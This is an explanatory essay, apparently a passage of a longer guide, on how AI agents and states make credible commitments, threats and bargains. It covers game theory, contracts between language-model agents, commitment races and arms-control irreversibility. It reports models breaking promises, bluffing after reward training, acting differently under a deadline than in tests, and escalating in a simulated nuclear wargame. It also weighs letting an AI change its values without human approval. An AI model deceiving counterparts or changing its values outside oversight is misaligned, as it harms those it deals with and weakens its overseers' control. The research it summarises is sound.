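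The commitment can fail because the third party has a reason to waive the deposit. If the challenger enters anyway, the third party can expect to receive nothing, because the defender will fight and get its deposit back. If the third party agreed to waive the deposit, the defender could yield, which would make the defender better off by 4 and the challenger better off by 8. Together, they could pay the third party up to 12 for the waiver, so a challenger that foresees this deal will enter.

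Schelling noticed the same flaw in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. One remedy is to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation is impractical. Another is to use an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

Contracts have a similar limit, because a party that is owed something can usually waive it. They therefore suit promises better than threats. A buyer with a delivery guarantee wants the supplier to honour it and may sue if it doesn't, but the target of a threat would gladly release the other side from carrying it out. Contracts also depend on a court that can establish what happened and make the loser pay, and its ruling may come long after the buyer needed the goods.

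An agent can also promise something it has no power to deliver. *Empty Commitments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a user "A colleague will call you back" when it has no way to assign the call to anyone. One agent can't directly commit another, so the user has no reason to expect a call.

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds money and pays it out automatically when certain conditions are met. The parties don't have to trust a third party to keep the deposit, but there is also no judge to forgive an honest mistake. The program gets information about the outside world only through a data feed, so anyone who controls the feed can control the payment. Some smart contracts have an administrator who can pause or replace the code, so the parties must still trust a person. An agent should check for such powers before it relies on a smart contract. A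 smart contract can only move the money it holds, so even a perfect one can't deliver goods or fight a challenger.

Future dealings can give a defender a reason to carry out its threat, as a deposit would, because its reputation is at stake. Suppose fighting today would convince a later challenger to stay out. The defender loses 4 today by fighting instead of yielding, but gains 8 later, when it gets 10 instead of 2. This only works in public, because later challengers have to know what the defender threatened and what it did.

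AI agents pose an additional problem because an operator can shut down one with a bad record and start another under a new name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore treats a persistent identity as necessary for reputation to work. Even a persistent identity may not be enough if the developer replaces the model behind the name, because one model's good record is weak evidence of how a different model will behave.

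### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents could in principle show each other the code that will make their decisions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004 as "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

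Suppose two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both cooperate and get 10. If one player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

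Requiring identical text makes cooperation fragile, because one extra space in either program would lead both to defect. A program could instead predict what its opponent will do by analysing its code, but that is hard to do reliably, and two programs that simulate each other may never finish. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) mentions a 2013 tournament in which program analysis was so unreliable that the best entries ignored their opponents' code.

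Openness doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that players can always submit programs that ignore their input, so the equilibria of the original game remain equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) developed a more general theory in *A commitment folk theorem*. In their model, each player chooses a device, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer with fixed instructions, that responds to the device the other player chose. Players can also choose not to commit. The paper proves that in any two-player game, a suitable set of devices can support every achievable pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. The theorem doesn't determine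 which of these many outcomes the players should settle on.

Commitments that depend on each other can be contradictory. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment instead of the resulting price. If both advertisements list a price of $500 and promise to undercut the other's listed price by $50, both shops sell at $450.

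Such commitments can also hurt people who have no part in them. When every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, none can win customers by charging less, so each earns the most by charging the monopoly price.

Language models can already write programs of this kind. The models tested in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) wrote code that reads an opponent's program and adapts to it. But a language-model agent's own decisions depend on billions of weights, which nobody can read like a short program. The other side would also need proof that the code it has read is the code that will run.

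### Committing to forget

Secure hardware can supply that proof. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer where a program can run without anyone, even the computer's owner, being able to read its data or interfere with it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explores how an AI agent could use one to commit to forgetting something.

One use is to solve a problem in selling information, known as Arrow's information paradox. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying for it, but once the buyer has inspected it, there is no need to pay. The seller therefore won't show it, and the buyer won't offer much for something unseen. With secure hardware, the sale could work as follows:

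1. The buyer's agent runs inside the secure environment, and the seller checks which program is running there.
2. The seller sends the information in a form that only this environment can decrypt.
3. The agent inspects the information and decides whether to buy it at the agreed price.
4. If the agent buys, the environment releases the information in exchange for the payment. If it doesn't, the environment deletes the information and reports only the decision.

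The deletion has to be irreversible. An agent that preferred reversible actions might keep its notes in case the buyer reconsidered, but it would then have taken the information without paying. Even after perfect deletion, the buyer still knows the agent's decision, which can reveal something about the information. If the agent was supposed to buy a rival's formula only if it was better than the buyer's own, the buyer can infer from a refusal that the rival's formula isn't better.

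A seller can also gain by forgetting its customers. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a customer visits a shop on two days and wants at most one item each day. The item is worth the same to the customer on both days, and the seller knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If the seller remembers what happened on the first day, it will charge more on the second day to a customer who bought. Customers expect this and hesitate to buy. In equilibrium, the seller charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who value the item at 0.6 or more buy it. On the second day it charges those customers 0.6 and everyone else 0.3. Its average revenue is

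0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

A seller that forgets charges 0.5 on both days. Half of all customers buy twice, so its average revenue is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Customers lose more than the seller gains. Their average benefit, the value of what they buy minus what they pay, falls from 0.325 to 0.25. A commitment to forget can therefore leave customers worse off, even though it sounds like a favour to them.

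Everything depends on the hardware, which must have three properties:

- Nobody outside the secure environment can read the data in it, including the computer's operator.
- Nobody can alter the program or its data while it runs.
- Someone at a distance can verify that a particular program is running on genuine secure hardware.

Researchers have already extracted secrets despite these protections by measuring a processor's timing, exploiting the way it runs instructions ahead of time, and watching which parts of memory a program uses. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge these attacks and note that careful programming and techniques for disguising memory access can reduce the risk. The seller also has to examine the buyer's program, because genuine hardware will run even a program that sends a copy of the information elsewhere.

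*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies parties who can reveal private information on the condition that the other side has made a suitable commitment. In some cases, this lets them reach an efficient agreement that they couldn't reach if they could only disclose unconditionally.

### An experiment with binding contracts between AI agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models cooperate better when they can write binding contracts. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player has 14 red chips and the other has 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the goal square. A player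 scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's future moves but can break those promises. The models played under instructions to be selfish. Each player could finish alone on 20 of the 80 boards, each needed the other on 20, and only one needed help on 40.

Before play began, the models could negotiate a contract for up to eight turns. One type of contract listed the squares on which each player would pay for the other, and a program transferred the chips automatically. A player that couldn't pay when a transfer came due scored 0. Another type kept the agreement in natural language, and a judge model read the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move. The table compares games with these contracts to games without one. Normalised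 joint reward is the players' combined score divided by the highest combined score possible.

| Measure | No contract | Program-enforced | Natural-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised joint reward, all boards | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Both players finished, boards where each needed the other | 61% | 79% | 46% |

A third type, which let players share the points they earned for finishing, had little effect on average and produced a joint reward of 0.78.

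The players seem to have treated incomplete natural-language contracts as if they were complete. On the boards where each player needed the other, they needed four chips from each other in total, but both kinds of contract covered only about 2.6 squares per game, so the players still had to make further deals. They proposed 1.4 deals per game under natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 under program-enforced ones. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under program-enforced ones. Poor enforcement doesn't explain the natural-language result, since the judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves.

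Three of the six models account for almost all of the average improvement from program-enforced contracts. Qwen-3-30B's joint reward rose from 0.52 to 0.82, Qwen-3-235B's from 0.66 to 0.90, and GPT-4.1's from 0.72 to 0.88. The other three, Haiku-4.5, LLaMA Maverick and LLaMA Scout, already scored between 0.84 and 0.97 without contracts and hardly changed.

Contracts helped most when one player was unreliable. Without them, Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises when it played against itself. On boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points against Qwen-3-30B when moving first and 3.2 when moving second. With program-enforced contracts, those scores rose to 54.0 and 48.5.

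On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player had no significant gain. Contracts also helped less in a version where players swapped chips immediately, with joint reward rising only from 0.81 to 0.84. That makes sense, because such a swap gives neither side a later chance to break a promise.

All six models date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on each board with each type of contract, but ran the other models only once per combination. Newer models may not be more trustworthy partners. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites another 2026 comparison in which models that reasoned better defected more readily in one-off games.

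CT-Bench also had no overseer who could cancel a contract, so we can't tell from it how much an override would reduce cooperation. Its boards were fully visible from the start, and Wyse and colleagues caution that program-enforced contracts may do worse where the parties can't foresee every outcome. A principal would most want to be able to cancel a contract in those same situations.

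## Committing in advance when bargaining

In the bridge example, only the defender could bind itself, but in most negotiations both sides can. A commitment that would win a concession from a flexible opponent causes the negotiation to break down if the opponent is bound too.

Suppose two parties have to split $100. Before they meet, each chooses whether to bind itself to demanding $60 or stay flexible, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one party gets.

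| This party | If the other binds | If the other stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Binds | 0 | 60 |
| Stays flexible | 40 | 50 |

Each party does best by doing the opposite of the other. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In one equilibrium the first party always binds and the second always yields, and in another they swap roles, but the parties need some way to know who has which role. If nothing distinguishes them, each has to randomise. Let p be the chance that the other party binds. Binding is worth 60(1 − p), and staying flexible is worth

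40p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 10p.

The two are equal when p = 0.2. Each party therefore binds a fifth of the time and expects $48, which is $2 less than if neither could bind. Both bind 4% of the time, and then both get nothing.

Bigger demands leave both parties much worse off. If the binding demand is $80, a party that yields gets only $20, and the same calculation gives p = 0.6. Each party's expected payoff is then $32, and both get nothing 36% of the time.

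### Commitments that may not hold

Real commitments sometimes fail, as when a union leader who has sworn never to accept less than a 10% rise accepts 6%. Schelling argued that bargainers who try to commit at the same time, unsure whether their attempts will hold, risk a deadlock. The economist Vincent Crawford formalised this in 1982. In his model, two bargainers decide simultaneously whether to attempt a commitment, and each then learns privately how much they would lose by backing down. They fail to agree if both would lose too much. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's main result: when large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

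Parties can clash more often when their commitments might fail than when they always hold. Suppose that in the $80 game each attempt to bind has a 10% chance of holding, and a party whose attempt fails is flexible again. Attempting is the better choice whatever the other party does, because the other will probably turn out to be flexible. Both parties therefore attempt to bind, and they clash 1% of the time. If attempts hold half the time, attempting is still the better choice, and they clash 25% of the time. If attempts always hold, there are equilibria in which one party binds, the other yields and they never clash.

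Parties that bargain repeatedly have another reason to commit in advance, because a concession today can become a precedent. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a share between half and all of the surplus. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they divide it the way they last did. Each additional unit is worth less to a player than the one before, so an equal split produces the most total benefit.

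Pei shows that if today's split has no effect on later ones, no player in equilibrium commits to a share smaller than the whole surplus. Committing to one's usual share or less has a downside and no benefit. Once both players know that, committing to a moderately larger share is also a mistake, because a player does better by sometimes demanding everything and otherwise staying flexible.

When splits do set precedents, the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player who stayed flexible to avoid that small loss could face a demand for everything, which would then become the precedent. Committing to half guards against this, and both players can do it without clashing, which they could not if each demanded 60%. Pei proves only that such equilibria exist, and a clash in the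 model loses only one period's surplus, so the result offers little reassurance to parties who might not survive a first clash.

People seem to find the equal split easily. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros. One person proposed a split and the other could reject it, in which case the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit, visibly and irrevocably, to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder would commit to 10 euros, since the proposer would get only 2 by refusing. Most responders asked for about half, or a little more. When both people could commit at the same time, both tended to commit to half. By the later rounds, pairs with commitments lost almost no money, while pairs without them still lost a significant amount. But these people were dividing cash and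 largely agreed on what was fair. AI agents from different developers may not agree on what is fair when they bargain over something harder to divide.

### The commitment race

In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before the other does, so both bind themselves too early. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes the danger for advanced AI in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but it will also give in once credibly threatened, because giving in then has the better consequences. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate the terms.

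An agent commits first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment is made earlier in time. Capable agents can also learn about each other by prediction, so an agent that thinks carefully about its opponent may discover a commitment it then feels forced to accept. This gives each agent a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could end in disaster. Two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. Neither intends to exploit anyone, but they define bullying by different standards of a fair deal. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, neither can back out of a war.

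The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the first could use all 100 but the second only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first 66.7 and the second 33.3, which is two thirds of what each could use. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, together they demand 116.7 units. Bargaining theory doesn't settle which standard is right. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that outcomes approach a generalised Nash solution as both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* arrives at a third standard, the Kalai solution, for the case where backing down carries an extremely large penalty.

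Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could commit themselves this crudely, because they will weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing sooner, and this will lead them to commit earlier than is good for them collectively. One objection is that ruinous threats are rare among people. He replies that an AI might make itself unable to back down just by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less of a reputation to protect. And people do make brutal threats, especially where there is no authority to stop them. Another objection is that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before it's too late" would fall for so many similar arguments that it could never hurt anyone. He says less in reply to this, only that he hopes it is true but wouldn't count on it.

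Kokotajlo doesn't think disaster is the default outcome, and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. But the basic mechanism doesn't require unusual assumptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, gives a simple version in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could add a clause withdrawing its demand if the other's is incompatible. But then the other side would gain by making an incompatible demand, so both may leave the clause out.

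### Attempts to stop the race

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. The post is mainly about agents that bargain by simulating each other. Such an agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it doesn't look at the other's commitment until it has finished. Both agents then have a reason to choose demands that are likely to be compatible, and they can attach graded penalties in case the demands overlap.

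In the post's example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with x, then

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

so x = 47. A small misjudgement costs each side 3 points compared with an equal split, rather than everything. The same kind of rule, applied to two demands of 60, would leave each side with 20.

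Within days, the post's author found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment: it will yield to an opponent that made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged that opponent. But if many agents reason this way, they again benefit from making themselves immovable before they learn of others' exceptions, and the race to commit resumes. The author still makes the more modest but useful claim that graded penalties could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

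A different proposal is to delay when commitments become binding. Everyone registers commitments in a shared system that records when each was made and treats it as tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The party that registered later can make its decision depend on the earlier party's. Suppose Alice registers a demand for $60 and Bob registers the same demand a second later. Bob can file "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". If she does, she gets $60 and Bob gets $40, instead of both getting nothing. The decisions have to stay sealed, or the parties would race to announce that they won't withdraw.

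Such a system still rewards speed, since Alice gets more only because she was a second faster. Bob could also refuse to withdraw and hope that Alice withdraws instead. And the system only works if commitments made outside it are harder to make or to believe, which would require most of the powerful parties to join. But it gives everyone time to notice a clash, and it may let them find a better deal while they can still change their minds.

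A party can also protect itself by refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose Bob accepts a demand for $60 only 80% of the time. Alice then expects $48 from the demand, less than the $50 she could get from an equal split, so she has no reason to commit to it if she can predict his policy. If she commits anyway, Bob gets $32 on average instead of the $40 he would get by always accepting. This policy is much less destructive than a vow to punish all bullying, because two parties with slightly different ideas of fairness will still reach a deal most of the time.

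Some researchers hope that a better theory of rational choice would remove the race. They propose that agents should be "updateless", meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning the facts of their situation. For example, suppose somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads. Similarly, it can refuse to yield to a party that committed itself to exploit the agent, even though yielding would now be better. Others who foresee this refusal have less reason to commit themselves. Defenders add that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn something without being forced to act on it.

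Updatelessness may make an agent harder to exploit, but two updateless agents can still clash because each one's best policy depends on what it believed at the start. In the $60 game, binding is the better policy for anyone who puts the chance of the other party binding below 20%. If two updateless agents each put it at 10%, each expects 60 × 0.9 = $54 from binding and $49 from staying flexible, so both bind and get nothing. An updateless agent can plan to respond to some discoveries, but it has to decide in advance which ones, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. Extra intelligence may not help, since an opponent that also becomes more capable is harder to predict.

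### Making a clash less costly

Parties that can't rule out a clash can try to make it less harmful, but this makes binding more attractive and can leave them worse off. Suppose that in the $60 game, two bound parties get $20 each instead of nothing. If each still bound itself a fifth of the time, its expected payoff would rise from $48 to $48.80. But binding is now worth 60(1 − p) + 20p, which equals the value of not binding, 50 − 10p, when p is one third. At that rate, each party expects only about $46.70, and they clash 11% of the time instead of 4%.

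More generally, if the binding demand is d and each party gets k from a clash, then as long as the formula gives a probability no greater than 1, each party binds with probability

p = (d − 50) / (50 − k)

and expects

50 − (d − 50)² / (50 − k).

Raising k therefore always makes both parties worse off once they adjust. With a demand of $80 and a clash payoff of $20, p reaches 1, so both parties always bind and each gets $20, down from $32.

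A safe Pareto improvement avoids this. It is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for principals who send representatives to bargain on their behalf. The principals make a clash less harmful, but have their representatives bargain as if it were just as harmful as before. In the $60 game, the principals could make a clash cost less but tell their representatives to treat it as still worth nothing. The representatives would still bind a fifth of the time, and each principal would expect $48.80.

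This relies on the assumption, stated formally in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), that players will treat two games the same way if the games have the same strategic structure after removing options that no sensible player would choose. The principals then don't need to agree on what would be fair or predict how the representatives will bargain. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a friend chooses which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow, but can't tell which of several equilibria they will reach. If every possible outcome of the first game corresponds to an outcome of the second that is at least as good for both players, the friend can choose the second.

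Simulated conflict is one way to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. Two AIs agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Another way is a surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. Suppose a company expects criminals to threaten to delete its data. It makes its agent averse to anyone publishing a particular meaningless string of digits, and has the agent concede to threats of publication exactly as often as it would have conceded to threats of deletion. If publishing the digits is slightly easier for the criminals than deleting the data, they will threaten that instead. If the agent refuses and they carry out the threat, the company still has its data.

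*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) stresses that the other side has to believe the agent will respond in the same way. A company that secretly doesn't take the digits seriously is no better protected than before. The paper also compares surrogate goals with a commitment never to give in. That commitment harms the other side and so gives it a reason to resist, whereas surrogate goals leave it no worse off.

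*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) extends the idea to agents that submit programs able to read each other. Each program makes the demand it would have made anyway. If the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes a less wasteful outcome, which they adopt if the proposals match. Under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

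In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the parties play a "token game" that is only talk until they commit to act on its result. They also consider parties that can destroy some of their own gains, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. These methods substantially outperform earlier ones in the paper's experiments.

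Insurance could help in a version of the $60 game where a clash leaves each party with $20. An insurer pays each party 80 cents whatever happens, and takes both parties' $20 if they clash. Every outcome is then worth 80 cents more to each party than in the original game, where a clash left them with nothing, so their incentives are the same. Each still binds a fifth of the time and expects $48.80. The insurer always pays out $1.60 in total and collects $40 in the 4% of cases where the parties clash, so it breaks even on average.

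### Keeping demands where they were

All of these schemes fail if the parties demand more because they expect a clash to do them little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that would rule this out. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded had it known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side joins meets the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it never expected the scheme to protect it. The Center leaves open which condition other parties will insist on, but the agent's higher demand in this example makes a clash more likely with anyone who doesn't join.

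The parties might also insist on different schemes, which would recreate the bargaining problem they were trying to solve. An agent may need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If it chooses its demands first, knowing that the eventual threats won't hurt it, it has little reason to be moderate.

The Center worries that developers could rule out these schemes by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human. That exception would be risky, since an agent with subtly bad values might mistake some other change for a surrogate goal, or wrongly conclude that nobody was available. It would be safer for developers to decide on any surrogate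 goals in advance and add them during training, while people can still examine the result.

### What current models do with threats

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total, six games for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

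| Model | Wins with no deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme actions.

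Threats usually failed. Payne could observe the aftermath of 268 nuclear-level actions. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them, and after only 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use. The threats that succeeded came from players that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing badly. When two copies of Claude faced each other, each regarded the other as credible, yet they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7.

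On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude did so 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. It did so only 27% of the time at middle levels and 40% at high levels, usually going further than it had announced at both. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and went further at both low and high levels. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint when there was no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. As a deadline approached, it sometimes attacked opponents who had come to expect restraint. A developer who tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it was.

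The signals in Payne's games didn't bind anyone, so they show how models threaten rather than how they commit. The models were also playing assigned characters, one of them with a risk-tolerant leadership style, in games that one side had to win. Each deadline was paired with a different scenario, so the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Other experiments had milder results. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and reports that the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium. Some of those studies used models as old as GPT-3.5, and few reported how large the difference was. Communication may also help. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents in repeated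 games, including a version of Chicken, and found that their interactions were more stable when they could exchange non-binding messages before each move.

How developers train a model to bargain probably matters as much as which game it plays. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning to get better deals became stronger but less honest bargainers. Training buyer and seller together produced aggressive outcomes that favoured the seller and left the two with less in total than untrained agents achieved. A company that rewards its agent only for the price it gets could easily train it to bluff as well.

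### When to bind, wait or refuse to threaten

In the $60 game, binding gains $10 if the other party is flexible and loses $40 if the other party is bound. An agent should therefore bind only if it is at least 80% confident that the other party hasn't bound itself, and its principal should approve the commitment first. Binding makes the most sense when the agent can see that the other party is still flexible and can prove its own commitment immediately. Binding to a demand that both sides could make at the same time, such as an equal split, is also safer. For instance, a purchasing agent might commit to paying no more than the published market price and let the commitment expire at the end of the week.

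The agent should wait to commit if the other side could bind itself faster than either side can verify what the other has done. It should also wait if the two sides haven't compared their ideas of a fair deal, since each may sincerely regard the other's demand as an attack. A tentative commitment that becomes final on a known date gives both principals time to step in, like the waiting period before a cloud service destroys a key. If conflicting commitments would cause permanent harm, it is usually better to risk losing a few dollars to a faster rival.

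A promise from the other side is a good condition to attach to a commitment. "We will share our test results if you commit to sharing yours" gives the other side a reason to commit too, whereas "we will withdraw our demand if you make a bigger one" invites a bigger demand. The parties should also agree on a cheaper fallback in case bargaining fails, such as binding arbitration instead of a lawsuit. Each party can place its demand in a sealed record before learning whether the other will accept arbitration, so that it can't demand more because the other accepted. To keep the prospect of arbitration itself from raising demands, the parties would have to seal them before anyone suggested it.

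An aligned agent can tell a supplier that the agent's company will buy elsewhere if the price doesn't fall, provided this is true. The company is entitled to leave and would do so in its own interest. The agent should refuse to threaten anything its principal has no right to do, such as leaking the supplier's files, or anything that would mainly hurt outsiders. It should also refuse to make threats it wouldn't carry out, because that is deceptive and would work only if nobody could stop the agent from carrying them out. If the principal wants to make a lawful but severe threat, the agent can explain the likely consequences and leave the principal to issue it.

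An agent that receives a threat should tell its principal before it concedes or retaliates, unless the principal has already set a policy. It should also check whether the other side acted by accident. Payne's players couldn't tell an accidental escalation from a deliberate one, but a company's agent can often ask the other side.

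## Disarming so that rearming is hard

Two states that fear a conflict with each other can each give up some of the weapons they would use in it. Each then has to judge how quickly the other could rearm.

### What irreversibility means in an arms agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as having nuclear weapons, forbids its other members from acquiring them, and obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty's text does not mention irreversibility, but its members adopted the principle at their 2000 review conference, where the fifth of 13 agreed steps applied it to nuclear disarmament and related arms control. At the 2010 review conference, all members committed to irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out their treaty obligations. The conference also encouraged the five nuclear-weapon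 states to declare any plutonium and highly enriched uranium their armed forces no longer needed, and all states to support legally binding checks that this material never returns to military use.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have never agreed on what "irreversibility" means, as Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2021) points out, and few members' national reports explain how they apply it. Later conferences haven't settled the matter. According to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026), the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, much as those in 2015 and 2022 had over other regional disputes.

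Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish irreversible steps towards disarmament from a world that stays disarmed. A state can turn a warhead's uranium into reactor fuel, which is nearly irreversible, and then enrich more uranium for a new warhead.

No nuclear disarmament is technically irreversible, because a determined state can always rebuild. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) reports that most experts therefore treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. The usual measures are the cost and difficulty of rearming, the time it would take and how likely others would be to notice. An agreement can succeed if rearming is so slow, expensive and visible that no government would seriously consider it.

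States can disagree about how hard disarmament must be to reverse. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Under a 2000 agreement, each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, at first mainly by burning it in reactors. But the United States later preferred to dilute its share and store it as waste, Russia objected, and the programme ended with no agreed method. Russia also worried that American bombers converted to carry only conventional weapons could be converted back, but both countries successfully carried out the treaty that covered them.

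### Four cases

| Case | Destroyed or handed over | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1990–1991 | Six nuclear bombs and an unfinished seventh | The highly enriched uranium, under international inspection |
| Ukraine, 1992–1996 | About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads and a few thousand shorter-range ones | Nuclear power stations, missile factories and expertise |
| Chemical weapons, 1997–2023 | All declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes | Small amounts for research and protection, and the civilian chemical industry |
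| Smallpox virus, since 1980 | Nearly all known laboratory stocks | Collections in one American and one Russian laboratory |

South Africa built and dismantled its bombs in secret. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them only in 1993, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check the dismantling afterwards. Mayhew and colleagues describe the access South Africa gave the agency as unprecedented. Inspectors confirmed that the bomb components were gone and that South Africa had destroyed the specialised equipment or converted it to peaceful use. They also recorded the destruction of software. Since the country kept its uranium and many of its experts, it could probably rebuild faster than most states could build bombs from nothing. Its disarmament has lasted mainly because inspectors watch the uranium and no South African government has had a strong reason to rearm.

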